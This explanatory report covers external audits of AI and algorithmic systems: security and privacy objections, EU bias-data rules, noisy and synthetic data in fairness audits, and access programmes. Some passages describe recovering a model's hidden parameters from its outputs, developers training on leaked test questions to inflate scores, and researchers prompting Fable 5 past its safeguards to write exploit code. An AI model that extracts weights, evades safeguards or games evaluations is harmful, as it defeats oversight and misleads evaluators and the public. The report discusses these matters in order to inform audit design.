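A trade secret lawsuit can't retrieve a stolen AI model, though it can compensate the owner. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's monitoring, remove its safeguards and pass it on. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, note that training the most advanced models costs tens of millions of dollars and that governments increasingly treat the security of weights as a national security matter. They add that attackers could use details of a model's safeguards to bypass them.

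Even grey-box access can leak part of a model. In its last step, a language model multiplies a list of h internal numbers, a, by a matrix W to get a score for each possible next word:

z = Wa.

The list z may contain 100,000 scores, but they all come from the same h numbers, so at most h such lists can be independent of one another. Someone who collects enough lists can therefore work out h, which developers often keep secret. In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues spent less than $20 using a more advanced version of this attack to recover W, up to certain mathematical transformations, for two of OpenAI's smaller models.

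The law requires developers to take such risks seriously. Under the AI Act, developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks must protect them with adequate cybersecurity. California's SB 53 lets developers redact their published safety documents for security reasons, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as those reasons permit, and keep the full text for five years. Neither rule gives a developer a general right to refuse auditors, and there are usually ways to reduce the risk without refusing:

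| Risk | Control | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of the weights | The auditor runs tests on the developer's computers and can't copy the model | A dishonest or careless auditor, as with any employee |
| Reconstruction from detailed outputs | Contracts, limits on queries and automatic detection of suspicious patterns | The monitoring may reveal the auditor's tests |
| Leaks of dangerous instructions or ways round safeguards | Secure storage, and time to fix a flaw before publication | Readers can't check the most sensitive details |
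| Ideas that help competitors | Confidentiality, redaction, and limits on work for other developers | Auditors can't forget what they have learned |

The risk of theft is a good reason not to send an auditor the weights, because an outside copy gives thieves a second target, perhaps with weaker defences. But an auditor working on the developer's computers poses roughly the same risk as one more employee with the same permissions. Leading developers also run their models in data centres that belong to cloud companies, so they already know how to give outsiders a limited role in handling weights. A developer that rejects every such arrangement for auditors needs to explain why auditors are more dangerous than its contractors.

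Controlling where auditors work does much less to stop ideas from reaching competitors. Bucknall and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given result about every eight months. If so, a competitor that learned eight months of improvements could train an equally good model with half the computing power. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, and neither company can inspect what METR's staff remember. Assigning a separate team to each developer would reduce the risk.

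Developers may have good reason to withhold details of a training method if the audit doesn't depend on them. An auditor can check whether a company monitors its internal agents without learning how it trained them. But if the question is whether training rewarded deception, the auditor needs to see the training method, and the developer should show it to a small team under strict terms.

### The people in the records

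Privacy differs from the other two grounds because it protects the people in the data as well as the company. An applicant who told an employer about a disability did not agree to share this with a university or a newspaper, and if the information leaks, the applicant suffers most. The company therefore can't simply waive the objection, as it could with its own secrets.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires anyone who uses personal data to have a legal basis, to use the data only for purposes compatible with the one it was collected for, and to take no more than they need. A stricter rule covers "special categories" such as ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, health and sexual orientation, which generally can't be used without a specific exception, such as explicit consent or a law permitting research with safeguards. Sex and age are not special categories,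 so an employer can't cite the stricter rule as a reason for refusing to compare men's and women's scores.

An auditor can test a privacy objection by asking for less identifying data. An employer that withholds names and interview recordings but offers scores without them is probably trying to protect its applicants. If it also refuses to give pass rates for groups of several thousand people, which identify no one, it is probably worried about what the audit would find. When the auditor needs individual records, remote analysis or a secure research room exposes them to fewer people than sending out copies would. The European Commission applied similar reasoning to X, which had to find a lawful way to transfer data instead of rejecting every researcher outside the EU.

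### Bias audits and the 2026 amendment

The GDPR made some discrimination harder to find. A bias audit may need special categories of data, such as applicants' ethnic origin, and *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) pointed out that the regulation had no EU-wide exception for detecting bias.

In the US, data is more often unavailable because nobody collected it. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (Chien, Zink and Chen, 2025) examines 15 legal actions over algorithmic discrimination. When the insurer Allstate settled a case about allegedly discriminatory premiums, it could not notify the affected customers individually because it had no record of their race. Lenders generally may not ask about race, except for mortgages, where they must report data on their applicants. People suing Navy Federal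 Credit Union could therefore cite research that used these public reports to study racial disparities in mortgage lending.

The AI Act originally let only the developers of high-risk systems use special categories of data to detect and correct bias. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, extends this permission to organisations that use such systems, and to the developers and users of other AI systems and models. Their use of the data must be "strictly necessary". The Commission had proposed a looser test, but legislators restored the strict one, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The EU's data protection bodies had recommended the strict test in January, the National Law Review reported.

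The new Article 4a sets six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- The organisation limits re-use of the data and applies strong security, including pseudonymisation.
- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents it.
- No other party receives the data or has access to them.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
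- Its records explain why it needed the data.

The fourth condition appears to exclude outside auditors. *On Algorithmic Fairness and the EU Regulations* (2024) reads the identical condition in the original Act this way. In its example, a European company building recruitment software may not share sensitive data with overseas researchers who specialise in unbiased AI. A court might take a narrower view, because under the GDPR a contractor that handles data on a company's instructions doesn't count as a third party. But an auditor who takes instructions from the company is no longer independent of it. A safer option would be for the company to run the auditor's code itself and return only group totals.

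The fifth condition makes later audits harder. If an employer finds a gap between ethnic groups, corrects it and deletes the data, an auditor who arrives a year later can't repeat the calculation. The employer could still keep the code and the group totals, and it will also have records of the process. A checklist in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) covers whether logs record every access to the sensitive data, and whether the company has justified not using anonymised or synthetic data. Checking all this might not tell an auditor whether the correction had worked.

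### Guessing who belongs to which group

Auditors who lack data on ethnicity sometimes estimate it from names and addresses. The best-known US method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, combines census figures on surnames and neighbourhoods:

P(group | surname, area) ∝ P(group | surname) × P(area | group).

Suppose 60% of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 40% are white. The applicant lives in an area home to 1 in 10,000 of the country's Black residents and 3 in 10,000 of its white residents. Multiplying the surname and area figures gives a ratio of 0.6 × 1 for Black to 0.4 × 3 for white, or 0.6 to 1.2, so the estimated probability that the applicant is Black falls from 60% to one third.

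Even random errors in guessing applicants' race can hide discrimination. A tool that passes 200 of 1,000 Black applicants and 300 of 1,000 white applicants fails the four-fifths rule, because the Black applicants' pass rate is 67% of the white applicants' rate. If the auditor guesses wrongly for a random quarter of each group, the group labelled Black contains 750 Black and 250 white applicants, of whom 150 + 75 = 225 pass. In the group labelled white, 225 + 50 = 275 pass. The ratio is now 82%, so the tool appears to meet the rule.

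Errors are rarely random, though, and they can also exaggerate a disparity. For example, the method is more likely to misclassify Black people who live in mostly white areas, and their incomes or credit records may differ from those of other Black people. In 2013 US regulators used such estimates in a case against the car lender Ally, which agreed to pay $98 million over higher interest rates for minority borrowers. Researchers funded by the industry later argued that the method overstated such disparities. Chien and colleagues call for ways to include the uncertainty about each person's group in the final measure of discrimination.

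Estimates are still useful for deciding where to investigate, and Meta agreed to use a version of the method to check how it delivers housing adverts. But surnames and addresses reveal little about disability, and some European countries, including France, have no census data on ethnicity to calculate the probabilities from. Estimates may not avoid the legal restrictions either, because the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that data which indirectly reveal someone's sexual orientation are sensitive data, and an estimate of ethnic origin probably is too.

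### Why auditors need privacy too

Auditors also have information to protect. Bucknall and colleagues describe the problem using sets. Let Pₘ be what the model's owner wants to keep private and Rₑ what the evaluator needs from the owner. Let Pₑ be what the evaluator wants to keep private and Rₘ what the owner needs from the evaluator. There is a mutual privacy problem when

Pₘ ∩ Rₑ ≠ ∅ and Pₑ ∩ Rₘ ≠ ∅,

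meaning that each side needs something the other wants to keep private. The evaluator may need the training data. The owner may need to know that the evaluator is keeping to the agreed rules, but watching the evaluator at work could reveal the test questions.

A developer that sees the test questions in advance can train its model to answer them. Suppose a model can correctly answer 60% of a 500-question test, and 200 of the questions leak. If the developer trains the model to get all of those right, its score will rise to (200 + 0.6 × 300)/500, or 76%, though it has become no more capable. Even without the questions, an organization that knows how its system will be scored may be able to inflate the result. If an auditor counted only the fraudsters caught, a welfare agency could get a perfect score by making its fraud detector flag every claimant.

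Bucknall and colleagues draw a comparison with the Volkswagen scandal, in which software recognised an emissions test from signs such as the steering wheel's position and then changed how the engine ran. An AI developer could cheat by simpler means, because it usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the system throughout. Most evaluators send their questions through the developer's own interface and can't verify a promise not to record them. The organisers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, therefore tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set of questions and held back the fully private ones.

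One objection is that secret tests are harder to scrutinise. Bucknall and colleagues find this compelling, and suggest that an independent body could accredit evaluators instead. Another objection is that developers know their models best and could help evaluators. After an early evaluation by the team that became METR, Anthropic said it could have helped find more problems if it had known the evaluators' methods. Bucknall and colleagues answer that developers can provide much of this help without seeing the tests, by giving evaluators more information about the model.

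Their argument is strongest for tests that auditors want to reuse. It matters less for an audit of past hiring decisions, because an employer can't change scores a tool has already given by retraining it, although it could still tamper with the records. Because of the same concern, EU rules let the Commission make a developer switch off logs during an evaluation. Voluntary evaluators have little power to demand this, since a developer that dislikes their terms can refuse the evaluation. But Bucknall and colleagues also warn that a badly designed legal requirement could favour evaluators too much and compromise the model's security.

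### Audit-washing

Companies that give auditors little access may still benefit from having been audited. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* uses the term "audit-washing" for inadequate audits that falsely assure people that a company complies with laws or norms. For example, an outside privacy assessment that Google submitted to US regulators suggested perfect compliance, although courts had ruled against the company in several cases during the same period. Such assessments measure a company against its own goals.

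The same criticism applies to HireVue's audit. The company's press release quoted a conclusion that its assessments worked as advertised on fairness and bias, but the auditors had reviewed the documentation for only one of them. Suppose a review like this would pass 95% of fair tools and 80% of unfair ones. A reader who thought a tool was as likely to be fair as unfair should be only 54% confident that it was fair after it passed. The review is therefore weak evidence of fairness, and the company misleads readers when it presents it as proof.

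An audit can also have little effect when the company is free to reject its recommendations. Facebook commissioned a civil rights audit in 2018, and the auditors' final report in 2020 severely criticised its decisions on hate speech and on posts by President Trump. The company's chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, said it would not make every change the auditors called for, and nothing obliged it to. More access would have changed little, because the auditors had already found serious problems.

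Some restricted audits do not help the company's image. METR's heavily redacted report still showed that Anthropic's public account was too reassuring, and METR was allowed to say whether its conclusions depended on the missing evidence. An auditor without that right should hesitate to accept narrow access, because the company can advertise the audit while the auditor cannot say what it was not allowed to see.

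## What reduced or anonymised data do to an audit's results

Instead of its full records, a company with privacy concerns can offer an auditor a small sample, records with some columns removed, totals with random noise added, or artificial data that imitate the real data. All of these reduce the risk to the people in the data, but some can also make a biased system look fair. Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025), in *Access Denied*, measured how often this happens by simulating audits in which they already knew roughly what the auditor should find.

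### How the simulated audits worked

The researchers chose one of the simplest auditing tasks, measuring whether a model treats two racial groups differently. They used two public US datasets.

| | Parole in Georgia | Health cover in New York |
|---|---|---|
| People | 25,835 people released on parole, 2013–2015 | 221,702 people under 65 on low incomes, 2015–2018 |
| What the model predicts | Whether the person will reoffend within three years | Whether the person has public health insurance |
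| Imagined use | Deciding whom to release | Finding people without cover, to offer them help |
| Groups | 14,847 Black, 10,988 white | 45,515 Black or Native American, 176,187 white |
| Model's accuracy | 68% | 77% |
| Records kept for the auditor | About 7,750 | About 66,500 |

For each dataset, they trained a model on a random 70% of the records, as the audited organisation would, and gave the simulated auditor the other 30%. They repeated this with 100 random splits so that the results didn't depend on a single split. Within each split, they resampled the auditor's records 500 times and recalculated the gap between the groups each time (bootstrapping). They used the range containing 95% of the results as the baseline, in place of the true gap.

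They then degraded the auditor's data in one way at a time. For each kind of damage, they checked how many new estimates fell inside the baseline range and whether the auditor would still reach the right conclusion.

Both models had fairly small racial gaps, so the researchers also created a version of each case with a large gap. They relabelled 95% of the people who received a positive prediction as members of the disadvantaged group and the rest as members of the privileged group.

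### Measuring the gap

For parole, the main measure is the statistical parity difference (SPD). AIF360, an open-source toolkit for measuring bias, defines it as

SPD = Pr(ŷ = 1 | A = 1) − Pr(ŷ = 1 | A = 0),

where ŷ is the model's prediction and A is 1 for the disadvantaged group and 0 for the privileged group. This is the demographic parity gap from the hiring example, except that it keeps its sign. In the study, a negative value means that Black people are worse off. For the formula to work this way, ŷ = 1 has to stand for the favourable prediction, as it does in TrustyAI's *Bias metrics*, the documentation of another toolkit. If the model predicts that 27% of Black parolees and 34% of white parolees will not reoffend, the SPD is 0.27 − 0.34 = −0.07.

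The SPD ignores whether the predictions came true. Zaccour and colleagues think this suits parole, because historical racial bias in policing affects who gets rearrested. For health cover they use the average odds difference (AOD), which does take the true outcomes into account. AIF360 gives the formula as

AOD = ½ [(FPR₁ − FPR₀) + (TPR₁ − TPR₀)].

The favourable prediction here is that someone has no public cover, because it leads to an offer of help. The true positive rate (TPR) is then the share of people without cover whom the model correctly identifies, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of people with cover whom it wrongly marks as lacking it. Suppose the TPR is 80% for Black people and 90% for white people, and the FPR is 36% for Black people and 44% for white people. The AOD is ½ [(0.36 − 0.44) + (0.80 − 0.90)] = −0.09, so Black people are more likely to miss out on help.

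An auditor with poor data can make three kinds of error. In a type 1 error, the auditor reports a disparity that doesn't exist. In a type 2 error, the auditor misses one that does. In a reverse error, the auditor finds a disparity but names the wrong group as disadvantaged, which could lead the organisation to adjust its system in favour of the group that already has the advantage.

### How many records are enough

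The gap in a random sample differs from the true gap by chance. The typical size of this difference, called the standard error, is

SE = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₀(1 − p₀)/n₀],

where p₁ and p₀ are the two groups' rates and n₁ and n₀ the numbers of people in the sample from each group. A sample of 1,000 parolees with the same racial mix as the Georgia data contains 575 Black and 425 white people. If the true rates are 0.27 and 0.34, then

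SE = √[(0.27 × 0.73)/575 + (0.34 × 0.66)/425] ≈ 0.030.

The true gap of 0.07 is about 2.4 standard errors from zero, so about 1% of samples would show the gap in the wrong direction. With 500 records, the standard error rises to 0.042 and that share rises to about 5%.

The auditor is much more likely to miss the gap than to report it in the wrong direction. An auditor who reports a disparity only when the 95% confidence interval excludes zero will miss this gap in about a third of samples of 1,000 and about 60% of samples of 500.

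For a gap of this size, Zaccour and colleagues report higher rates of reversal: over 10% at 1,000 records and 25% at 500. One reason is that they drew a small sample and then resampled from it, which roughly doubles the variance and would raise the calculated rates to about 5% and 12%. Each of the 100 splits also produced a slightly different model with its own true gap, which widens the spread further, though perhaps not enough to explain all the remaining difference. An auditor who gets one random sample from one fixed model doesn't face this extra variation, so the hand calculation is probably closer to that auditor's risk of a reversal. But it assumes that the company chose the records at random.

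Small samples matter less when the model is highly biased. The auditor may then misjudge the size of the gap, but is very unlikely to get its direction wrong.

### Group totals and the Dutch childcare case

In the study's first access scenario, the auditee gives the auditor only a confusion matrix for each group. The matrix contains four counts, showing how many people the model correctly and incorrectly gave each of the two predictions. These counts are enough to calculate both the SPD and the AOD.

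Zaccour and colleagues pair this scenario with an investigation by the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. The Dutch tax office had pursued supposed fraud in childcare allowances so harshly that the scandal brought down the government. The institute wanted to know whether the tax office had also discriminated by ethnic origin. According to the institute's account on the website of Equinet, the network of European equality bodies, it requested data on everyone who received the allowance in 2014 and 2018, and compared parents of foreign descent with those of Dutch descent.

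For each of the tax office's practices, the investigators made a table of four numbers: how many people in each group the office had selected, and how many it had not. They then calculated an odds ratio,

OR = (a/b) / (c/d),

where a and b are the numbers of selected and unselected parents of foreign descent, and c and d the same for parents of Dutch descent. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference. One rule selected parents who had large allowances and high risk scores, and its ratio for 2018 was 3.52. The institute calculated that if half of all parents were of foreign descent, about 78 of every 100 people selected under this rule would be too.

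The ratios for the other practices ranged from 1.19 to 16.10. NL Times' *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often* (2022) reported that, across all forms of supervision, parents of foreign descent were on average up to twice as likely to be selected. The institute concluded that the evidence was enough to presume indirect discrimination, so the tax office would have to prove in each case that it had not discriminated.

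The totals were enough for that conclusion, but the investigators needed individual records to produce them, so they had more access than the scenario assumes. Data protection rules required the records to stay in the tax office's computer systems, so the investigators worked within those systems. The first set of data took about five months to arrive. Nobody had systematically recorded which parents the office had accused of intent or gross negligence, so compiling that table required a manual search of the notes on each case. An auditor who could only request existing totals could not have obtained it.

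### Why totals survive added noise

Data holders sometimes add random noise to totals so that nobody can work out one person's details from them. Differential privacy sets a precise standard for this protection. It guarantees that any published result would be almost as likely if one person's record were missing. Formally, a method of publishing M is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one person's record, and any result r,

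Pr(M(D) = r) ≤ e^ε × Pr(M(D′) = r).

The number ε is called the privacy budget, and smaller values give more protection. At ε = 0.5, including a person's record can make a result at most 1.65 times as likely. At ε = 0.05, the limit is 1.05 times.

A data holder can meet this guarantee for a table of counts by adding random noise to each count. The noise comes from a Laplace distribution, which peaks at zero and falls away on both sides. Its average size is 1/ε, so each count is wrong by 2 people on average at ε = 0.5 and by 20 at ε = 0.05. One person changes a count by at most 1, so the noise makes it hard to tell whether that person is included.

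The noise affects the audit more when the groups are small, because the amount of noise is the same however many people the counts cover. The table below shows this for the parole example, with a true gap of 0.07 and noise added to all four counts for each group.

| Records | ε | Average noise per count | Error from sampling | Error from noise | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 2 people | 0.030 | 0.009 | 0.031 |
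| 1,000 | 0.05 | 20 people | 0.030 | 0.088 | 0.093 |
| 5,000 | 0.05 | 20 people | 0.013 | 0.018 | 0.022 |

With 1,000 records and ε = 0.5, the noise adds almost nothing to the auditor's existing uncertainty. With the same 1,000 records and ε = 0.05, the combined error is larger than the gap, but with 5,000 records the same noise has little effect. This matches simulations by Zaccour and colleagues, in which ε of about 0.5 was enough for reliable conclusions with 1,000 records, and 0.05 could be enough with more than 5,000.

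They therefore consider noisy totals suitable for routine publication. The trial at LinkedIn and Dailymotion also returned noisy totals to outside researchers.

Noise is a bigger problem for small groups. In a comparison with only 20 disabled applicants, noise at ε = 0.5 would typically shift their reported pass rate by about 0.15. Each further table about the same people uses more of the privacy budget, so an auditor can't keep asking for new breakdowns until the cause of a disparity becomes clear.

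### Missing columns and missing values

In the second scenario, the auditor has individual records that include each person's group and what actually happened to them. Either the records also include the model's predictions, or the auditor can get them by querying the model. ProPublica had such data for COMPAS. In 2021 Koulish and Evans used records obtained through court orders to audit the system US immigration authorities use to assess the risk posed by people they might detain.

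Companies often remove columns to protect privacy, which has no effect on the measured gap if the records already include the model's predictions. But if the auditor has to run the model on the records, the predictions will be based on incomplete information. Zaccour and colleagues removed columns one at a time, starting with those that had the least influence on the model's predictions. The estimates became unreliable after they removed five to seven of the 18 columns in the parole data, but after only two or three in the health data, where the predictions depended on more of the columns.

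When the true gap was large, missing columns pushed the estimate towards zero, so an auditor would underestimate the disparity or miss it. This may be partly because the researchers created the large gaps by assigning people to groups according to the model's original predictions, so any change to those predictions would weaken the link between prediction and group. The effect could be smaller in a real system, but auditors should still worry about it, because they often don't know which columns the model uses and so can't tell that one is missing.

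Gaps in the records can also be more common in one group than in another, as in the pymetrics audit. To simulate this, the researchers deleted between 1% and 60% of the values in the five most important columns, but only for the disadvantaged group. The missing values made a disparity appear where the model had treated the groups about equally, and made large disparities look slightly smaller.

Even with only 1% of the values missing, some estimates fell outside the baseline range (72% on average stayed inside), though often the auditor's conclusion would not have changed. With 20% missing, only 6% stayed inside. An auditor can at least check for this problem by comparing the share of blank entries in each group.

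### Rebuilding the model, and the French benefits case

In the third scenario, the auditor has individual records without the model's predictions and can't query the model. If the auditor knows the model's type and settings, they can train a copy on 70% of the records and test it on the rest.

For the same number of test records, auditing a copy of the model gave results about as reliable as auditing the original. But training the copy uses up most of the data. In the parole case, the auditor would have needed about 160% more records than the baseline audit for 90% of the estimates to fall inside the baseline range. The auditor also needs accurate details of the original model, which a company that refuses to share predictions may not provide.

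Zaccour and colleagues' real-world example is the algorithm that CNAF, France's family benefits agency, uses to choose which recipients to check for overpayments. Each month the algorithm gives recipients a score between 0 and 1, and a score near 1 triggers a check. The digital rights group La Quadrature du Net spent months trying to get the source code. The agency argued that fraudsters could exploit it, and at first released a version with almost all the variable names hidden. It eventually handed over two old models, used between 2010 and 2018, with a few variables still masked.

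The French auditors therefore had a formula but no records of real recipients, the opposite of the situation in the scenario. According to La Quadrature du Net's *Scoring of welfare beneficiaries*, they invented several families with two children, varied details such as income, employment and disability, and calculated each family's score. Families on minimum income benefits, and a family with a disabled parent in work, scored much higher than a well-off couple. Lighthouse Reports' *How We Investigated France's Mass Profiling Machine*, based on much of the same material, also reports higher scores for single parents and people on disability benefits.

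Invented profiles can show which traits raise a score, but not how many real people have those traits or how often the agency checked them, so the auditors could not have calculated an SPD from such profiles. La Quadrature du Net presents its scores as indicative only, because it had to guess many of the roughly 30 details that each profile needed.

Fifteen organisations challenged the algorithm before France's highest administrative court in October 2024, and ten more have since joined them. La Quadrature du Net reports in *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) that the agency published the code of its current model on 15 January 2026, and mentions an internal study from 2025 that recognised the algorithm's discriminatory effects. But the current model had only come into use that month. In its observations to the court, La Quadrature du Net (2026) noted that on 28 January it had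 requested the previous model, which was in use when the challenged decision was made, and had received no reply. The campaigners therefore had the code of earlier and later models, but not of the one at issue.

CNAF says it designed the new model to limit the risk of discrimination. Outsiders can now read the code, but to test that claim properly they would also need data on the people the model selects.

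### Synthetic data

Synthetic data are artificial records that a program generates after learning the patterns in real ones. They appeal to companies because the auditor can explore a full table in which no row describes a real person. Some consultancies and nonprofits recommend them for audits.

Zaccour and colleagues tested four generators, producing 100 artificial datasets with each for both cases. These datasets gave the worst results in the study. One generator, PrivBayes, adds differential privacy to the data it produces, and its datasets always made the model appear to treat the groups equally, even when the true gap was large. Estimates from the other three reflected some of the difference between small and large gaps, but still understated the gaps. Where the gap was large, no generator produced estimates that overlapped with the baseline range.

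A generator can reproduce the distribution of each column and still lose the disparity between groups. In the parole example, about 57% of people are Black, and the model predicts that about 30% of all people will not reoffend. Suppose a generator reproduces both percentages exactly but assigns race and prediction independently. About 30% of each group will then have the favourable prediction, and the gap of 0.07 between the groups will disappear. Real generators preserve some of the relationships between columns, but an audit for discrimination depends on those relationships.

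The EU lets organisations use sensitive data to correct bias only if other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. These results suggest that synthetic data often wouldn't be enough, although other generators might do better. Synthetic data are safer for writing and testing code that will later run on the real records, which is how OpenMined uses its mock data.

### What an auditor should ask for

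Zaccour and colleagues tested only two datasets, with yes-or-no predictions and two racial groups, and their simulated auditor always knew each person's race and true outcome, which real auditors often don't. The journalists who investigated Rotterdam's welfare algorithm were denied data on true outcomes on privacy grounds, so they could compare selection rates but not error rates. Auditing risk scores or comparing smaller groups, such as Black women, would probably require more and better data. The researchers also tested each data problem separately, and they expect that several together would make a dataset unusable.

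Despite these limits, the study gives auditors good reasons to make some specific requests:

- The model's actual prediction for each person. This makes missing columns much less of a problem and avoids the need to rebuild the model.
- Enough records in each group to detect the smallest gap that matters. For the parole example, an auditor needs about 670 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.07, and roughly four times as many for a gap half that size.
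- An explanation of how the company chose the sample, which columns it removed, and how many values are missing in each group.
- If only totals are available, the four counts for each group, the number of people they cover and the value of ε. A finished fairness score is not enough, because the auditor can't work out the uncertainty or try another measure.
- Real records in a secure environment rather than synthetic ones to take away.

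*Meaningful Data Access for Quantitative Algorithm Audits* (2025), the researchers' summary of their work, recommends that organisations publish totals as a minimum and also let auditors analyse individual records securely. The Dutch investigation shows that secure analysis of individual records is practical even for very sensitive data, though the five-month wait shows it can be slow.

The summary also advises taking a worrying disparity seriously even when the data are imperfect, because incomplete data tend to hide disparities. This advice is sound for missing columns and synthetic data. But when values are missing mostly from one group's records, the gaps can produce a false disparity, so an auditor should rule this out before accusing anyone of discrimination.

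## The rules that decide who is admitted

Even a well-drafted request for data fails if the auditor doesn't qualify to make it. EU law sets the conditions for researchers, while AI developers set their own and can change them at any time. In the summer of 2026, the US government also began deciding who could use some of the most capable models, using criteria it did not publish.

### Vetted researchers under the Digital Services Act

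Researchers who want a platform's non-public data must meet the seven conditions in Article 40(8). The Act doesn't give a separate purpose for each condition, but most of the purposes are easy to infer.

| Condition | What applicants have to show | Likely purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliation | They belong to a university or another body whose main goal is research, and which is non-profit, reinvests its profits in research or has an officially recognised public mission | An institution can answer for any misuse |
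| Independence | They are free of commercial interests | Keeps the data from competitors and marketers |
| Funding | Who is paying for the research | Lets the coordinator check their independence |
| Data security | They can protect this particular data, and how | Protects users and trade secrets |
| Necessity | They need the data, for the period requested | Limits how much data leaves the platform |
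| Subject | The research concerns systemic risks in the EU, or measures against them | Ties access to the aims of the Act |
| Publication | They will publish the results free of charge within a reasonable time | Gives the public the benefit |

Coimisiún na Meán decided that the academics who asked for TikTok's data had failed on five of seven points, so a university job is not enough to qualify. Some of the conditions are also open to interpretation. For example, the Act does not define independence from commercial interests, and the duty to disclose funding suggests that a company grant doesn't automatically disqualify a researcher.

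Article 40(8) doesn't mention journalists, and a newspaper's main goal is not scientific research, so a reporter would normally have to join a university's project to get access. The Markup, for example, would have struggled to get Facebook's own records of which political groups the site recommended. Civil society groups have a better chance, because the Act's preamble allows "research organisation" to include groups that do scientific research to support a public-interest mission. A campaign group that only occasionally publishes a study might still fail to qualify.

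The rule on public data, Article 40(12), is broader because it has no affiliation condition. A nonprofit can qualify, and perhaps a journalist can too if the investigation counts as research.

Applicants can live anywhere, but Global Partners Digital's *EU DSA* (2026), a blog post from a human rights organisation, describes barriers for researchers outside Europe. They have to meet EU data security standards and understand several overlapping EU laws. Much of the available help is also European. The DSA40 Data Access Collaboratory, which supports applicants, listed only European researchers in its consortium. The condition on subject matter may be the hardest to meet. A researcher in Nairobi could request data on how TikTok affects Romanian elections, but not Kenyan ones, unless the comparison helped to explain a risk in the EU.

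Refused applicants learn what they did wrong, as the TikTok team did. They can correct the faults and reapply, but the coordinator then has another 80 working days to decide. They can also go to the national courts, which in Ireland would mainly consider whether the coordinator had acted lawfully, not whether it had made the best decision. A coordinator can later withdraw access from a researcher who no longer meets the conditions, but must first let them respond.

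### Developers' own programmes

OpenAI and Anthropic have both offered free credits to researchers who apply, up to $1,000 in OpenAI's case. The credits make testing cheaper, but researchers who receive them generally get the same black-box access as any paying customer.

Since April 2025 OpenAI has also required organisations to verify their identity before using some of its advanced models through the API. Someone in the organisation has to submit a government-issued document from a supported country, and each document can verify only one organisation every 90 days. This makes it harder for people to return under a new name after OpenAI closes their account for misuse. It also ends an auditor's anonymity. Sock-puppet audits depend on the company not knowing which users are invented, and an auditor with one passport can't open dozens of verified accounts.

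Trusted-user schemes offer models or settings that the public can't have. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber is for security specialists. The Pakistani group Digital Rights Foundation reports in *Restricted Access to Advanced AI Models Raises Governance and Equity Concerns* (2026) that OpenAI also released GPT-Rosalind, a model for the life sciences, only to selected "trusted" users. Anthropic's scheme, Project Glasswing, gives organisations models that are unusually good at finding flaws in software. Such schemes are meant to let people defend computer systems or develop medicines without giving criminals the same help.

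Auditors may also need access to model versions with fewer safeguards. In June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model: Fable 5, for the public, and Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for Glasswing partners. Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's filters to block some harmless security requests along with dangerous ones. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), blocked requests go to an older model, Opus 4.8, and the user gets a notice. An auditor testing Fable 5's hacking ability could therefore partly measure Opus 4.8 instead. Testing Mythos 5 would measure this ability better, but Anthropic offered it to partners for defending software, not for auditing the model.

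*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, draws a similar distinction between governments, independent evaluators and security researchers, because each needs a different kind of access. It asks who sets the levels of access, on what published criteria, and what someone refused a level of access can do about it. Some security researchers have complained that they don't understand what kind of access they have been given.

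Developers exclude whole countries too. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in China or Russia, among other places. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban to companies anywhere that are majority-owned by companies based in countries it doesn't serve, citing legal and security risks. Exclusions can also have commercial or regulatory motives. Meta's licence for Llama 4, for instance, gives no rights to people living in the EU or companies based there, although they can use products that others build with the model. An auditor based in the EU therefore has no licence to download and test weights that Meta offers to the public elsewhere.

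A developer can usually refuse an applicant to any of these programmes without giving a reason, and no outside body hears appeals.

### The June order on foreign nationals

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released the two models, the US Commerce Department ordered it to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The order relied on export control law, under which showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the US can count as exporting it, a "deemed export". Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

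The government cited national security. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day, Anthropic wrote that the letter gave no details of the concern and that the company had received only verbal evidence. Anthropic believed the directive was prompted by a method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. It later named Amazon researchers as the source. They had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

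Anthropic argued that the finding was minor, reporting that in its tests eight other models, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down, but *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic’s Frontier AI Models* (Poireault, 2026) reports that 54 security professionals also asked the government to lift the order. They argued that other models could do the same work and called for an open, scientific process for assessing such risks.

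The government relaxed the order in two stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a group of American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. In a letter quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), the department stated that Anthropic no longer needed a licence, even for deemed exports. But the department kept the power to withdraw access again, as Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported two days later.

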